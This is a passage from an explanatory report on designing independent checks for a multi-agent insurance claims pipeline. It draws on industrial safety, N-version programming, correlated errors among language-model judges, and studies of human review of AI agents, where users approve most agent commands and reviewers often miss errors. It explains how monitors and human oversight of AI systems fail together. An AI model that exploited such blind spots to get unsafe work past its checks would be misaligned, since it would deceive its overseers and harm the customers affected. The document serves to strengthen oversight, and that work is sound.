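| Policy agent applies the wrong clause | 20 | $3,000 | $60,000 |
| Assessor agent miscalculates | 10 | $500 | $5,000 |
| Writer agent states the wrong amount | 5 | $1,000 | $5,000 |

The insurer considers adding a check straight after the reader agent. Another model reads the amount from the photograph without seeing the first result, and a program compares the two. The check costs 10 cents a claim, finds 80% of misreadings and raises a false alarm on 2% of correct amounts.

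It also considers an end check before payment, in which an agent compares the proposed decision with the customer's documents and the policy. The check costs 50 cents a claim, finds 60% of each kind of error and stops 5% of correct claims. In both cases, a member of staff spends 20 minutes on each stopped claim, which costs $20, and corrects any error.

| Check, in the order added | Harm avoided a month | Cost a month |
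|---|---|---|
| Second reading | $48,000 | $970 |
| End check | $49,200 | $1,950 |
| Another end check | $1,970 | $1,500 |

The first two are clearly worth having. The end check would catch some of the same misreadings as the second reading, so adding the second reading to it would prevent only another $19,200 of harm, but that is still about 20 times what the second reading costs. The insurer can decide without a precise error rate, because the second reading on its own would pay for itself even if the reader agent misread only one quote in 3,000.

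The third row assumes that a second end check would find only 6% of the remaining errors, as the later checks in the snowball study did with errors the first check had missed. On that assumption, adding the check would gain less than $500 a month and delay about 49 customers whose claims were correct. If its misses were independent of the first end check's, it would prevent about $19,700 of harm, so whether to add it depends almost entirely on how much the two checks miss the same errors.

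The existing reviewer agent could save at most $5,000 a month by catching the writer agent's errors, and a program could catch the same errors for almost nothing. The insurer should instead make the reviewer agent the end check and give it the customer's documents and the policy. It should be able to hold the payment or letter and return the claim to the stage that went wrong. Refusal letters need this check as much as payments do, because a customer who believes a wrong refusal may never dispute it.

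In the storm claim, the second reading would probably have returned $18,000, where the reader agent had returned $1,800. The mismatch would have stopped the claim before any other agent used the figure. The corrected payment would have been $17,500, so the $10,000 rule would have sent the claim to the claims handler.

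## Preventing checks from failing together

A second check is useful only if it catches errors that the first one misses. Engineers who design chemical plants and fuel depots have long had to estimate how often a second safeguard will work when the first fails, because major accidents there usually happen only when several safeguards fail at once.

### Layers of protection in a process plant

In a vessel where a chemical reaction builds up pressure, for example, a basic control system reads a pressure sensor and adjusts the flow into the vessel. If the pressure still climbs, an alarm sounds and an operator shuts off the flow by hand. If that doesn't work, a separate safety system, with its own sensor and valve, stops the process automatically. The last layer is a spring-loaded relief valve that opens at a set pressure and vents the vessel without any electronics.

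*Layer-of-protection analysis* estimates how often all of these would fail. It multiplies the rate of the triggering event by each layer's probability of failing when the plant needs it. Suppose the control system fails once in ten years, the alarm and operator fail one time in 10, and the safety system and the relief valve each fail one time in 100:

0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001 per year

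The estimate that the vessel would burst about once in a million years holds only if a failure in one layer doesn't make the others more likely to fail. A layer must not share a sensor with the other layers or with the triggering event, and no single cause, such as a power cut or a maintenance error, should be able to disable two layers.

Suppose the control system fails because its sensor sticks, and the alarm uses the same sensor. The alarm is then certain to fail too, so its factor is 1 instead of 0.1, and the vessel bursts once in 100,000 years. If the safety system also uses that sensor, the vessel bursts once in 1,000 years, which is a thousand times as often as with separate sensors, even though the plant has the same number of layers.

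The $10,000 rule in the claims pipeline is like an alarm on a shared sensor, because it relies on the reader agent's figure.

### How both safeguards failed at Buncefield

On 11 December 2005, a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England, and the vapour exploded. The Competent Authority's *Buncefield* (2011), the regulators' account of the causes, describes the tank's two safeguards against overfilling. A gauge displayed the fuel level in the control room and set off alarms at three heights. An independent switch, set above those heights, was supposed to close the pipeline valves and sound its own alarm.

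The gauge stuck at 3:05 a.m. while the tank was filling. All three alarms used its reading, so none sounded, and the supervisors relied on alarms to know when to act. The switch did not respond either. Petrol began to spill from the roof at about 5:37, and the resulting vapour cloud exploded shortly after 6:00. The explosion injured more than 40 people but killed no one, and the fire burned for five days.

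The switch had its own sensor, so it should have worked when the gauge failed. But it also had a lever for routine tests, and a padlock had to hold that lever in place between tests. Without the padlock, the lever could drop after a test and disable the switch. The manufacturer had not explained this, and the contractor that installed the switch apparently thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering.

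The two devices failed for different technical reasons, but they were under the same management, and the contractor that installed the switch also maintained the gauge. The gauge had stuck 14 times in the 102 days since the end of August, a rate of about 50 times a year, and nobody established why. Supervisors sometimes freed it themselves and did not always log the fault, and the operations manager did not know how often it happened. A designer who had assumed one gauge failure in ten years would have underestimated the rate by a factor of 500, although sticking was dangerous only when a tank was nearly full.

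The regulators also found that the unreliable gauge and the often inoperable switch each made the site depend more on the other. Managers never examined the two together.

Walls around the tanks should then have held the spilled fuel, but several leaked because the fire, part of the same accident, destroyed the sealant in their joints.

### Correcting for shared causes

Engineers often allow for such links with a *beta factor*, β, which is the share of a safeguard's failures that come from a cause it has in common with the others. If two checks each miss a share q of errors, the share that both miss is roughly:

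βq + ((1 − β)q)²

If two independent checks each miss 10% of errors, 1% of errors will get past both. If a fifth of each check's misses come from a cause that affects both checks, the share rises to 0.02 + 0.08², or about 2.6%. The first term covers the misses with a shared cause, which make up about three-quarters of the total, and the second covers misses that coincide by chance.

A third check of the same kind would lower the figure only to about 2.1%, and no number of checks could bring it below 2%. Halving β to 0.1 would lower it to 1.8% with two checks. When checks share weaknesses, making them more different can therefore help more than adding another.

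In the beta factor model, a shared cause defeats every check at once. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) uses a more gradual model, in which each wrong answer has its own chance of getting past a check. In this calculated example, half of the answers are right at the start, and the average check accepts every right answer and 30% of the wrong ones. The correlation between two checks' verdicts on a wrong answer is 0.3.

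| Checks in a row | Accepted answers that are right, if checks are independent | Accepted answers that are right, if checks are correlated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

Assuming that five checks fail independently understates the failure rate by a factor of 20. The first check removes the errors that are easy to spot, so a growing proportion of the errors that reach later checks are hard to spot. If the checks never catch certain errors, the percentage of accepted answers that are right stops rising before it reaches 100, however many checks are added. It can even fall if the checks also reject right answers. Han gives an example in which this happens even though a single check accepts right answers more than twice as often as wrong ones.

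An insurer can estimate the correlation by getting two verdicts on each of a set of known errors. The errors need to be ones the pipeline itself has made, because planted ones may be easier to spot. Han cites a study of 14 open models that, on average, missed 64.5% of their own errors when checking themselves but caught the same errors when someone else presented them.

### Twenty-seven programs for one job

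Software engineers once hoped to make failures independent by having several people write the same program separately and taking a vote among the outputs. This method, called *N-version programming*, assumes that people working separately make mistakes independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), by John Knight and STPA's developer, Nancy Leveson, tested that assumption.

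Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They accepted each version only after it passed 200 tests. They then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a trusted version.

The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If they had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed on the same case about 126 times. This actually happened 1,255 times, and in two cases eight programs failed together.

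About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as zero. The shared faults occurred at both universities, so a common teacher doesn't explain them. Some parts of the problem were probably harder for everyone.

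Knight and Leveson concluded that voting may be less reliable than the independence formula predicts, not that it is useless. They had tested one small problem and warned that the result might not extend to others. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the study, and the pair responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli went further in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that no feasible experiment could justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical systems need.

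Interest in N-version programming has revived because language models can write code cheaply, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). This makes it important to know whether different models make the same mistakes.

### Shared mistakes among language models

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared how 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. In a separate set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks. Some agreement above the random rate is to be expected, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different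 companies.

The second reading in the claims pipeline misses an error only if both models arrive at the same wrong figure. If the second model misread a third of the photographs that the first one misread, and gave the same wrong figure for 60% of those, the second reading would miss 20% of the first model's misreadings. The insurer assumed this rate when it decided to add the second reading. If the models' errors were independent, the second reading would miss far fewer.

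Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones had more mistakes in common, even after allowing for chance. They also asked nine models to grade the answers of 39 models without an answer key. The graders favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, and differences in accuracy did not fully explain this. For example, a Qwen model graded a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model as 67% correct, although on a multiple-choice version of the test the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

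Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what these similarities cost a panel. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli converted the average correlation between their errors, φ, into a number of effective votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With nine judges (k = 9) and a correlation of φ = 0.391, the panel was worth 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, about as often as its best member. On a similar set of sentences, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 percentage points. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong in 9.1% of cases, whereas the expected rate would be about 0.02% if they were independent.

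Choosing models from different companies did not solve the problem. The most closely correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a panel with the best judge from each family was worth only 1.93 votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation.

The sentences were often ambiguous, and Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as correct, so some of the "errors" are debatable. But the result was about the same in a test with definite answers, where the nine judges were worth 1.99 votes. Panels of people scored between 4.0 and 5.8, but this comparison favours people because a mistake most of them share counts as correct. Newer models have since replaced those on the panel, so an insurer would need to measure its own panel. An average can also hide where a check is useful. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) argues that a check's value may lie in the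 few cases where one vote can change the outcome.

The judges in Kohli's panel worked separately, but agents in a pipeline often see each other's answers and may adopt them, which is another way they can be wrong together. A confident message from another agent could sway a model much as the insistent user did in Watts and Sokol's experiment. The second reading avoids this because the second model never sees the first model's figure. Checkers that vote should likewise record their verdicts before they see the others'.

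### Voting through a million steps

Voting can work extremely well when errors are close to random. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025) describes a system called MAKER that solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player has to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and a single mistake would have counted as failure.

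MAKER gives each agent one move to make. The agent receives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and it returns the next move and the new position. Several agents attempt the same move until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to a single alternative, the right answer wins with probability:

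1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If an agent is right 99% of the time (p = 0.99) and k = 4, (1 − p)/p is about 0.0101, and its fourth power is about 0.00000001. The vote picks the wrong answer about once in 96 million steps, so a run of 1,048,575 steps has a 98.9% chance of containing no errors. Each step needs only about four votes on average. Without voting, the same agent would make its first mistake after about 100 steps on average. With k = 3, the chance of a perfect run would be about 34%. The actual run used k = 3, but its model, GPT-4.1 mini, made far fewer errors than one in 100.

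MAKER also discards suspect outputs, those in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, before they count as votes. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones, because the model had often started repeating the same reasoning. Discarding suspect answers had little effect on the average error rate, since they were rare, but it reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong, which are the steps where voting is most likely to fail.

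The formula only holds if the right answer is more likely than any wrong one at every step, not just on average. If an agent has a 40% chance of getting a particular step right and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, voting with k = 4 lowers the chance of success on that step to 16%. In the Hanoi run, one move needed 18 rounds of voting because many agents misread which disk was on top of a peg. The right answer won, but the run would have ended there if the mistake had been slightly more common.

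The same condition limits what voting can do for the reader agent. If the agent reads 95% of quotes correctly and each error is a random slip, a vote with k = 4 would be wrong about once in 130,000 claims. If it instead misreads the same 5% of photographs every time, the vote would still be wrong on 5% of claims, and it would make those errors look better supported. In METR's repeated runs, agents usually either always passed or always failed a task, which suggests that real work is closer to the second case.

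MAKER also needs the steps to be specified in advance. Its designers put the strategy in every prompt to test whether agents could carry out a plan, though an ordinary program could have carried it out too. Each step also had only one right answer, so a program could count matching votes. That would not work for letters to a customer, because two sensible letters would rarely match word for word. A version of MAKER whose agents also voted on how to divide the problem did well in early tests on multiplication, but a disputed insurance claim cannot be divided so cleanly. Voting suits steps such as reading a date or choosing from a short list of causes of damage, provided the mistakes on them are random.

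### When more safeguards reduce safety

Adding a safeguard can also make a system less safe. The attacks of September 11, 2001 led to calls for more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan gave three reasons why this might reduce security.

Adding redundant parts can make a system less reliable in three ways. The first is *common-mode error*, in which the added part creates a way for the whole system to fail. For instance, a guard might secretly work for the attackers. If one guard in 1,000 would do so, the chance of employing at least one is about 1% at a site with 10 guards and about 10% at a site with 100. The second is *social shirking*, where each guard makes less effort because others are on duty. The third is *overcompensation*, where people take greater risks because they feel protected.

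Replies to Sagan were mixed. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that guards affect one another's performance and so differ from spare parts in a machine. He thought the problem arose wherever managers decide how many people to assign to a safety-critical task. Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, replied that redundancy in Sagan's sense had little relevance to nuclear security, and preferred to base decisions on an assessment of the risks. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. A simulation can show that an effect is possible, but it can't establish how large the effect is at a real site.

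Sagan's argument is a reason to examine what each new safeguard can do and how people will respond to it, though it does not show that a second safeguard is usually harmful. In a claims pipeline, an extra agent that can edit the file or release a payment could do damage itself, so a checking agent should be able to hold work but not change it. The insurer would be overcompensating if it added the second reading and then, feeling safer, raised the $10,000 limit to $50,000. Supervisors at Buncefield sometimes let fuel rise past the high-level alarms when storage was short, which left less room for the switch to work. Shirking matters most among human checkers.

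### Ways to make checks more independent

The insurer can start by listing what each possible check has in common with the agent it is checking. For the $1,800 misreading of an $18,000 quote, the list might look like this:

| Check | What it shares with the reader agent | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer agent compares the letter with the file | The misread amount | Approves the letter |
| Same model reads the photograph again | The photograph and the model | Finds the error if it was a random slip |
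| Another company's model reads the photograph | The photograph and some of the same blind spots | Finds the error more often, but not always |
| Program adds up the separate items on the quote | The reader agent's reading of those items | Finds the error if the agent read the items correctly |
| Program compares the amount with one the customer typed in | Nothing that affects the reading | Finds the error unless the customer makes the same mistake |

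The last check probably gives the most benefit for the effort, since it needs only a box on the claim form and a line of code. Checking an original source is usually better than asking another model to review a summary, and checking a different original source is better still. Han likewise recommends changing the model family, the type of input or the source of evidence before adding more checks.

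A check can be independent of one cause of error and still be useless against another. The typed amount protects against misreading a blurry photograph but not against a forged quote, because the customer supplies both the amount and the quote. To detect a forgery, the insurer would have to contact the builder or compare the price with those for similar repairs.

Checks that use different methods are less likely to share weaknesses. A model can detect when a repair description doesn't match the photographs of the roof, while a program can confirm that the payment equals the quote less $500. The program is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same result, so persuasive wording can't make it approve a wrong sum. But it tests only what its author thought to include. *Pramana* (2026), a proposed protocol for verifying agents' claims, points out that software tests also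 miss bugs. If the model that wrote the assessor's calculation also writes the test for it, the same misunderstanding of the policy could end up in both. A claims specialist should therefore work out the expected answers for a set of test claims by hand.

The insurer should then measure how often the two checks miss the same errors. It could collect 100 amounts that the reader agent misread and run both checks on them. If each check misses 20 and they are independent, both should miss about four of the same amounts. If both miss the same 15, the second check catches only five of the 20 errors the first one missed, and the money would be better spent on a different kind of check. The insurer should repeat the test whenever the vendor changes a model, since an update could put the same model behind both checks without the insurer noticing.

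Checks also need monitoring while in use. The insurer can send a known error through each check every day, confirm that the alarm goes off, and then confirm that the check is switched back on. One named person should see the faults in all the checks together, and payments should wait while a check they depend on is out of order. At Buncefield, staff knew by early April 2004 that the tank's previous switch did not work, but they kept filling the tank until the replacement, the switch that needed a padlock, arrived in July.

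## Using people as checkers

The insurer's human claims handler receives every payment above $10,000 and every claim that an automatic check has stopped. Many builders rely on people more than this insurer does. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites the survey by Pan and colleagues, in which 74% of deployed agent systems relied mainly on people to evaluate the work.

To catch the reader agent's error in recording the $180,000 quote as $18,000, the handler would need the photograph of the quote, a few minutes to read it, and enough experience with roofs to doubt that $18,000 would cover so much damage. They would also need the power to hold the payment without getting into trouble for missing the day's target. If any of these is missing, the handler will probably sign without noticing the error.

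### How automation changes the people who watch it

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial process control. Engineers automate a job partly because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. But people who rarely do a job lose the skill to do it, and they are most likely to need that skill when something unusual has happened. Bainbridge also cited evidence that even motivated people lose attention within about half an hour when watching a display where little happens.

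A related problem is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept what an automated system reports and stop looking for other evidence. A handler might not open the photograph because the reviewer agent raised no concern, or might refuse a valid claim because the file gives the cause as flood. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the research and found automation bias in experts as well as beginners, and neither training nor instructions had prevented it. People monitored automation least well when they had other tasks to do at the same time, as most claims handlers do.

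Some evidence suggests that skills fade too. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel. After hospitals introduced AI assistance, the share of unassisted procedures in which doctors found a growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so a change in patients or effort could explain part of the fall.

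Gan and Gan also calculate how this could happen even in an organisation that plans without mistakes. In their example, staff with a mediocre automatic checker catch 86.8% of errors while it works and 75.0% when it first fails. With an excellent checker, they catch 99.3% while it works, but the organisation no longer finds it worthwhile to keep them in practice, and they catch only 21.5% when it fails. These figures come from a model rather than measurements, but they suggest that the insurer should have its handlers assess some claims from scratch, particularly if it expects them to take over during an outage.

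### Double checks in hospitals

Hospitals have long used a second person as a checker. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and Raban, 2021), observers followed 298 nurses in a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses of medicine. Hospital policy required a second nurse to check 3,563 of those doses. The nurses nearly always complied, but for 92.5% of these doses one nurse gave the other information that could influence the check. Only 36 doses (1.0%) had an independent check.

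Double checks made no detectable difference to errors where the policy required them. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the plausible range ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. Where checks were optional, nurses did one for about a quarter of doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower when they did. Nurses may pay more attention to a check they chose to do, or careful nurses may choose to check more often. Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

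These results are evidence against double checks as nurses usually do them. Westbrook and colleagues had only 36 independent double checks, too few to tell whether that kind works.

Simulations show that people can perform a check and still miss the error. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors were still correctable when the nurses reached the double check, and the double check caught none of them. In 14 of those cases, the nurses went over the incorrect step together without noticing the mistake. Participants in *Opioid Room of Horrors* completed a median of one of the seven steps in a double check.

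Some evidence favors double-checking. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* associates it with a 30% lower risk of missed doses. But *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a review of the research, lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the obstacles, and warns that a completed record does not prove that a real check took place. A handler at the insurer who opens a file and sees "Approved: $17,500" at the top knows the earlier answer before checking it, much like a nurse whose colleague has just read out the dose.

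### When someone else might act

A second checker can also make the first one less careful. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk over an intercom from separate rooms. One of the voices was a recording of a person who then seemed to have a seizure. The researchers varied how many other people each student believed were listening.

| People who could help, including the student | Students who sought help before the seizure ended | Chance that at least one person would, if they acted independently |
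|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 85% |
| 2 | 62% | 86% |
| 5 | 31% | 84% |

The last column is a calculation from the experiment's results. If people acted independently at these rates, the victim would be no safer with five listeners than with one, because the drop in each person's willingness to act would cancel out the benefit of having more people. Sagan feared the same kind of shirking among guards at nuclear sites.

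Later research supports the bystander effect but limits it. In 2011, Fischer and colleagues combined studies with more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping, though less so in dangerous emergencies. In 2020, Philpot and colleagues examined security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in three countries. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten conflicts, and intervention was more likely when more people were present.

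The insurer should probably worry more about shirking than the camera footage of street fights suggests, because a wrong figure in a claim file is far less alarming than a fight. If it wants two signatures on large payments, it could make one handler responsible for the amount and the other for whether the policy covers the loss, so that neither can assume the other has done the check.

### How people supervise AI agents now

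Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. An earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate does not prove that users are careless.

In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers each received one request to approve a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check using another model blocked 89% of the same commands.

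The testers were working in a practice environment with nothing of their own to lose, and Anthropic was arguing for the automatic check, so 13.6% may be too low for people guarding their own work. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the automatic check missed, so using both would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

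Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Some users may have changed their minds rather than found an error, but people seem to engage more with a few substantial decisions than with many small ones.

Experienced users approve individual steps less often. Blockchain News, reporting on an Anthropic study from February 2026, says that new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by the time they have completed 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's summary, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, describes this as intervening only when needed. The figures don't show whether users intervene at the right moments.

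The volume of AI-assisted work puts a different kind of pressure on reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told them to double their output with AI. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44 code changes a month, up from 21. Total volume had roughly tripled while the number of reviewers had grown by half, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

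| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that any person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer commented | about 39% | about 21% |
| Changes that an AI reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of careful attention to give, and they approved most of the extra changes without comment. Reid and colleagues call this kind of problem "oversight saturation" and warn that it can exist unnoticed long before any particular failure gets through.

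The share of changes that developers at the company later reversed stayed flat, and follow-up fixes did not clearly rise. Perhaps the AI reviewers made up for the lost human review, or perhaps that review had not been catching much. These measures of quality also miss many defects and any code that has become harder to maintain, as He and colleagues acknowledge.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that people typically reviewed AI-written changes in public AI code less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the figures by contributor eliminated the gap.

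### Why reviewers feel confident when they miss errors

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people supervise a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's program contained an error that the supplied tests did not detect. The researchers had warned everyone that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the error in 28 of 71 such tasks. In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

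Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the error and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went on repairs, so this doesn't prove that five more minutes would have been enough to deal with the missed errors. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the errors and beginners fixed 17%, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

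People paid closer attention after a visible failure, but apparently not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors when the previous task had visibly failed. When one correct task came between the failure and the hidden error, they fixed one of 11. The samples are small, but a handler who has just caught a bad claim may likewise relax again within a few files.

Better displays may not make people much more accurate at checking an agent's work. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a display that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Their 12 participants judged 77% of the agent's answers correctly with the new display and 73% with the standard one, a difference that chance could easily explain. With the new display, they found errors faster, but when they missed one, they were more confident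 that the agent was right. In an earlier round of the research, participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable.

The size of an error also affects whether people catch it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewing AI ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of planted errors, including 55% of the largest and 29% of the smallest. They wrongly flagged 10% of correct ratings.

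*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most research on human oversight uses artificial tasks like these. The insurer can't assume that a catch rate from any of these studies applies to claims.

### Whether rules should require human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the required oversight. He argued that requiring it can therefore do harm, by making a flawed system look safe enough to use and by shifting responsibility from the agencies and vendors behind the system to the person who operates it. Green proposed that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed.

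The hospital and Claude Code results support his doubts about what people can do. But they mostly concern checks that are hurried or done by people who already know the expected answer, and there is some evidence that better-designed review helps. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a pipeline of agents that carries out social science research. A person can stop the work at the choice of question, the choice of method and the decision to publish, and must approve the first two before seeing the final results.

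Adding these human decisions cut the share of runs with a serious failure from 35% to 20% when fixed programs handled the data, and from 70% to 45% when agents wrote the data code themselves. Each percentage comes from only 20 runs, so chance could explain either difference. The study's main comparison shows a much larger drop, from 72% to 16%, but it introduced the human decisions and the fixed programs together.

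Zhu and colleagues therefore give a reason to try well-placed review, but not enough evidence to assume that it works. Green's standard seems right here too, so the insurer should count the handler as a safeguard only once it has measured what the handler catches.

### Designing a review that catches errors

The insurer should start by asking for fewer reviews. A handler who has to approve every letter, record and payment will soon treat them all alike. It also helps if the pipeline can identify the cases that need a person. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems that were almost equally accurate on their own. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other only 29.6%, presumably because the second was better at identifying doubtful cases.

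The handler should also form a view before seeing the pipeline's answer. For a roof claim, the screen could show the photograph of the quote and reveal the pipeline's figure only after the handler has entered the amount. This makes the check independent, unlike almost all of the nurses' checks. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several methods of making people think before they accept AI advice. The methods reduced overreliance, but people tended to dislike the ones that worked best.

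The insurer can test whether these measures work by using *seeded errors*, known mistakes that it inserts into otherwise correct files and removes before any payment goes out. If the handler catches 30 of 50, the estimated catch rate is 60%, but with so few files the true rate could be from about 46% to 72%. As in tests of the automatic checks, the seeded errors should be as hard to spot as the pipeline's real ones.

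The insurer also has to count false alarms, since a handler who rejected every file would catch every error. Gan and Gan recommend a standard measure of how well a person distinguishes wrong cases from right ones:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve. A handler who catches 60% of errors and wrongly stops 10% of good claims scores 1.53. One who catches 80% but wrongly stops 30% scores 1.37. The second handler is more suspicious but no better at telling wrong claims from good ones. Even if each handler checked 100 wrong and 100 good claims, a gap that small could be chance, so the insurer should not use it to rank its staff.

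Seeded errors may also keep people alert, because rare targets are easy to miss. In a visual search experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did.

Finally, the insurer needs to limit how many files a handler reviews in a day. Otherwise, handlers will spend less time on each file in a busy week, and no report will show it. With a limit, the extra files form a queue that managers can see, and they have to find more staff or accept a delay.

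### The claims handler's day

Suppose the insurer's 1,000 claims a month arrive evenly over 20 working days, or 50 a day, and one handler has six hours a day for review. The insurer has added the second reading of the quote and the end check, with the same invented error rates as before. Together, the two checks stop about six claims a day, of which about 2.4 are wrong. Reviewing the six at 20 minutes each takes two hours. The handler then has four hours to look for errors in the other 44 claims, which contain about 0.8 errors a day, or 16 a month.

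| How the handler spends the time | Files a day | Minutes per file | Wrong files a day | Share caught | Errors caught a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that a check stopped | 6 | 20 | 2.4 | 80% | 39 |
| Remaining time: all other claims | 44 | 5.5 | 0.8 | 20% | 3 |
| Remaining time: 12 random claims | 12 | 20 | 0.2 | 60% | 3 |
| Remaining time: 12 risky claims | 12 | 20 | 0.4 | 60% | 5 |

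The last three rows are alternatives. The catch rates are guesses, which the insurer should replace with rates measured using seeded errors. The handler is assumed to do best when a check has pointed to a specific problem, and worst when there is time to read only the summary. In the last row, the 12 risky claims are also assumed to contain half of the remaining errors.

Most of the handler's value comes from the two hours spent on stopped claims, so those hours are worth protecting when the workload rises. The estimated benefit of the automatic checks assumed that staff correct every error a check finds. If they correct only 80%, a fifth of that benefit is lost. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of American food-benefit payments, treats the AI's detection rate and the reviewer's correction rate separately. Cutting either rate from 80% to 60% did about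 the same damage, so buying a better detector makes little sense if reviewers are too exhausted to correct the errors it finds.

In the remaining four hours, reviewing fewer claims more carefully helps only if the insurer chooses the right ones. A careful review of 12 random claims catches slightly fewer errors than a quick look at all 44. For the careful review to catch more, the 12 claims must contain more than a third of the remaining errors. Good candidates include large payments, refusals, and claims where an agent has marked an important fact as inferred.

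A 20-minute review costs $20, and the remaining errors cost an average of $2,000 each. If the handler catches 60% of these errors, a review pays for itself only when more than 1.7% of the claims are wrong. About 1.9% of the claims that pass both automatic checks are wrong, so reviewing them at random barely pays. The insurer should still include one or two random claims among the 12 reviewed each day, because otherwise it would never learn about errors in claims that look safe.

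## Tracing a failure to the agent and step that caused it

When a wrong decision gets past every check, the insurer has to find the cause before it can prevent another. Researchers use the term *failure attribution* for identifying which agent made the error that decided the outcome, and at which step.

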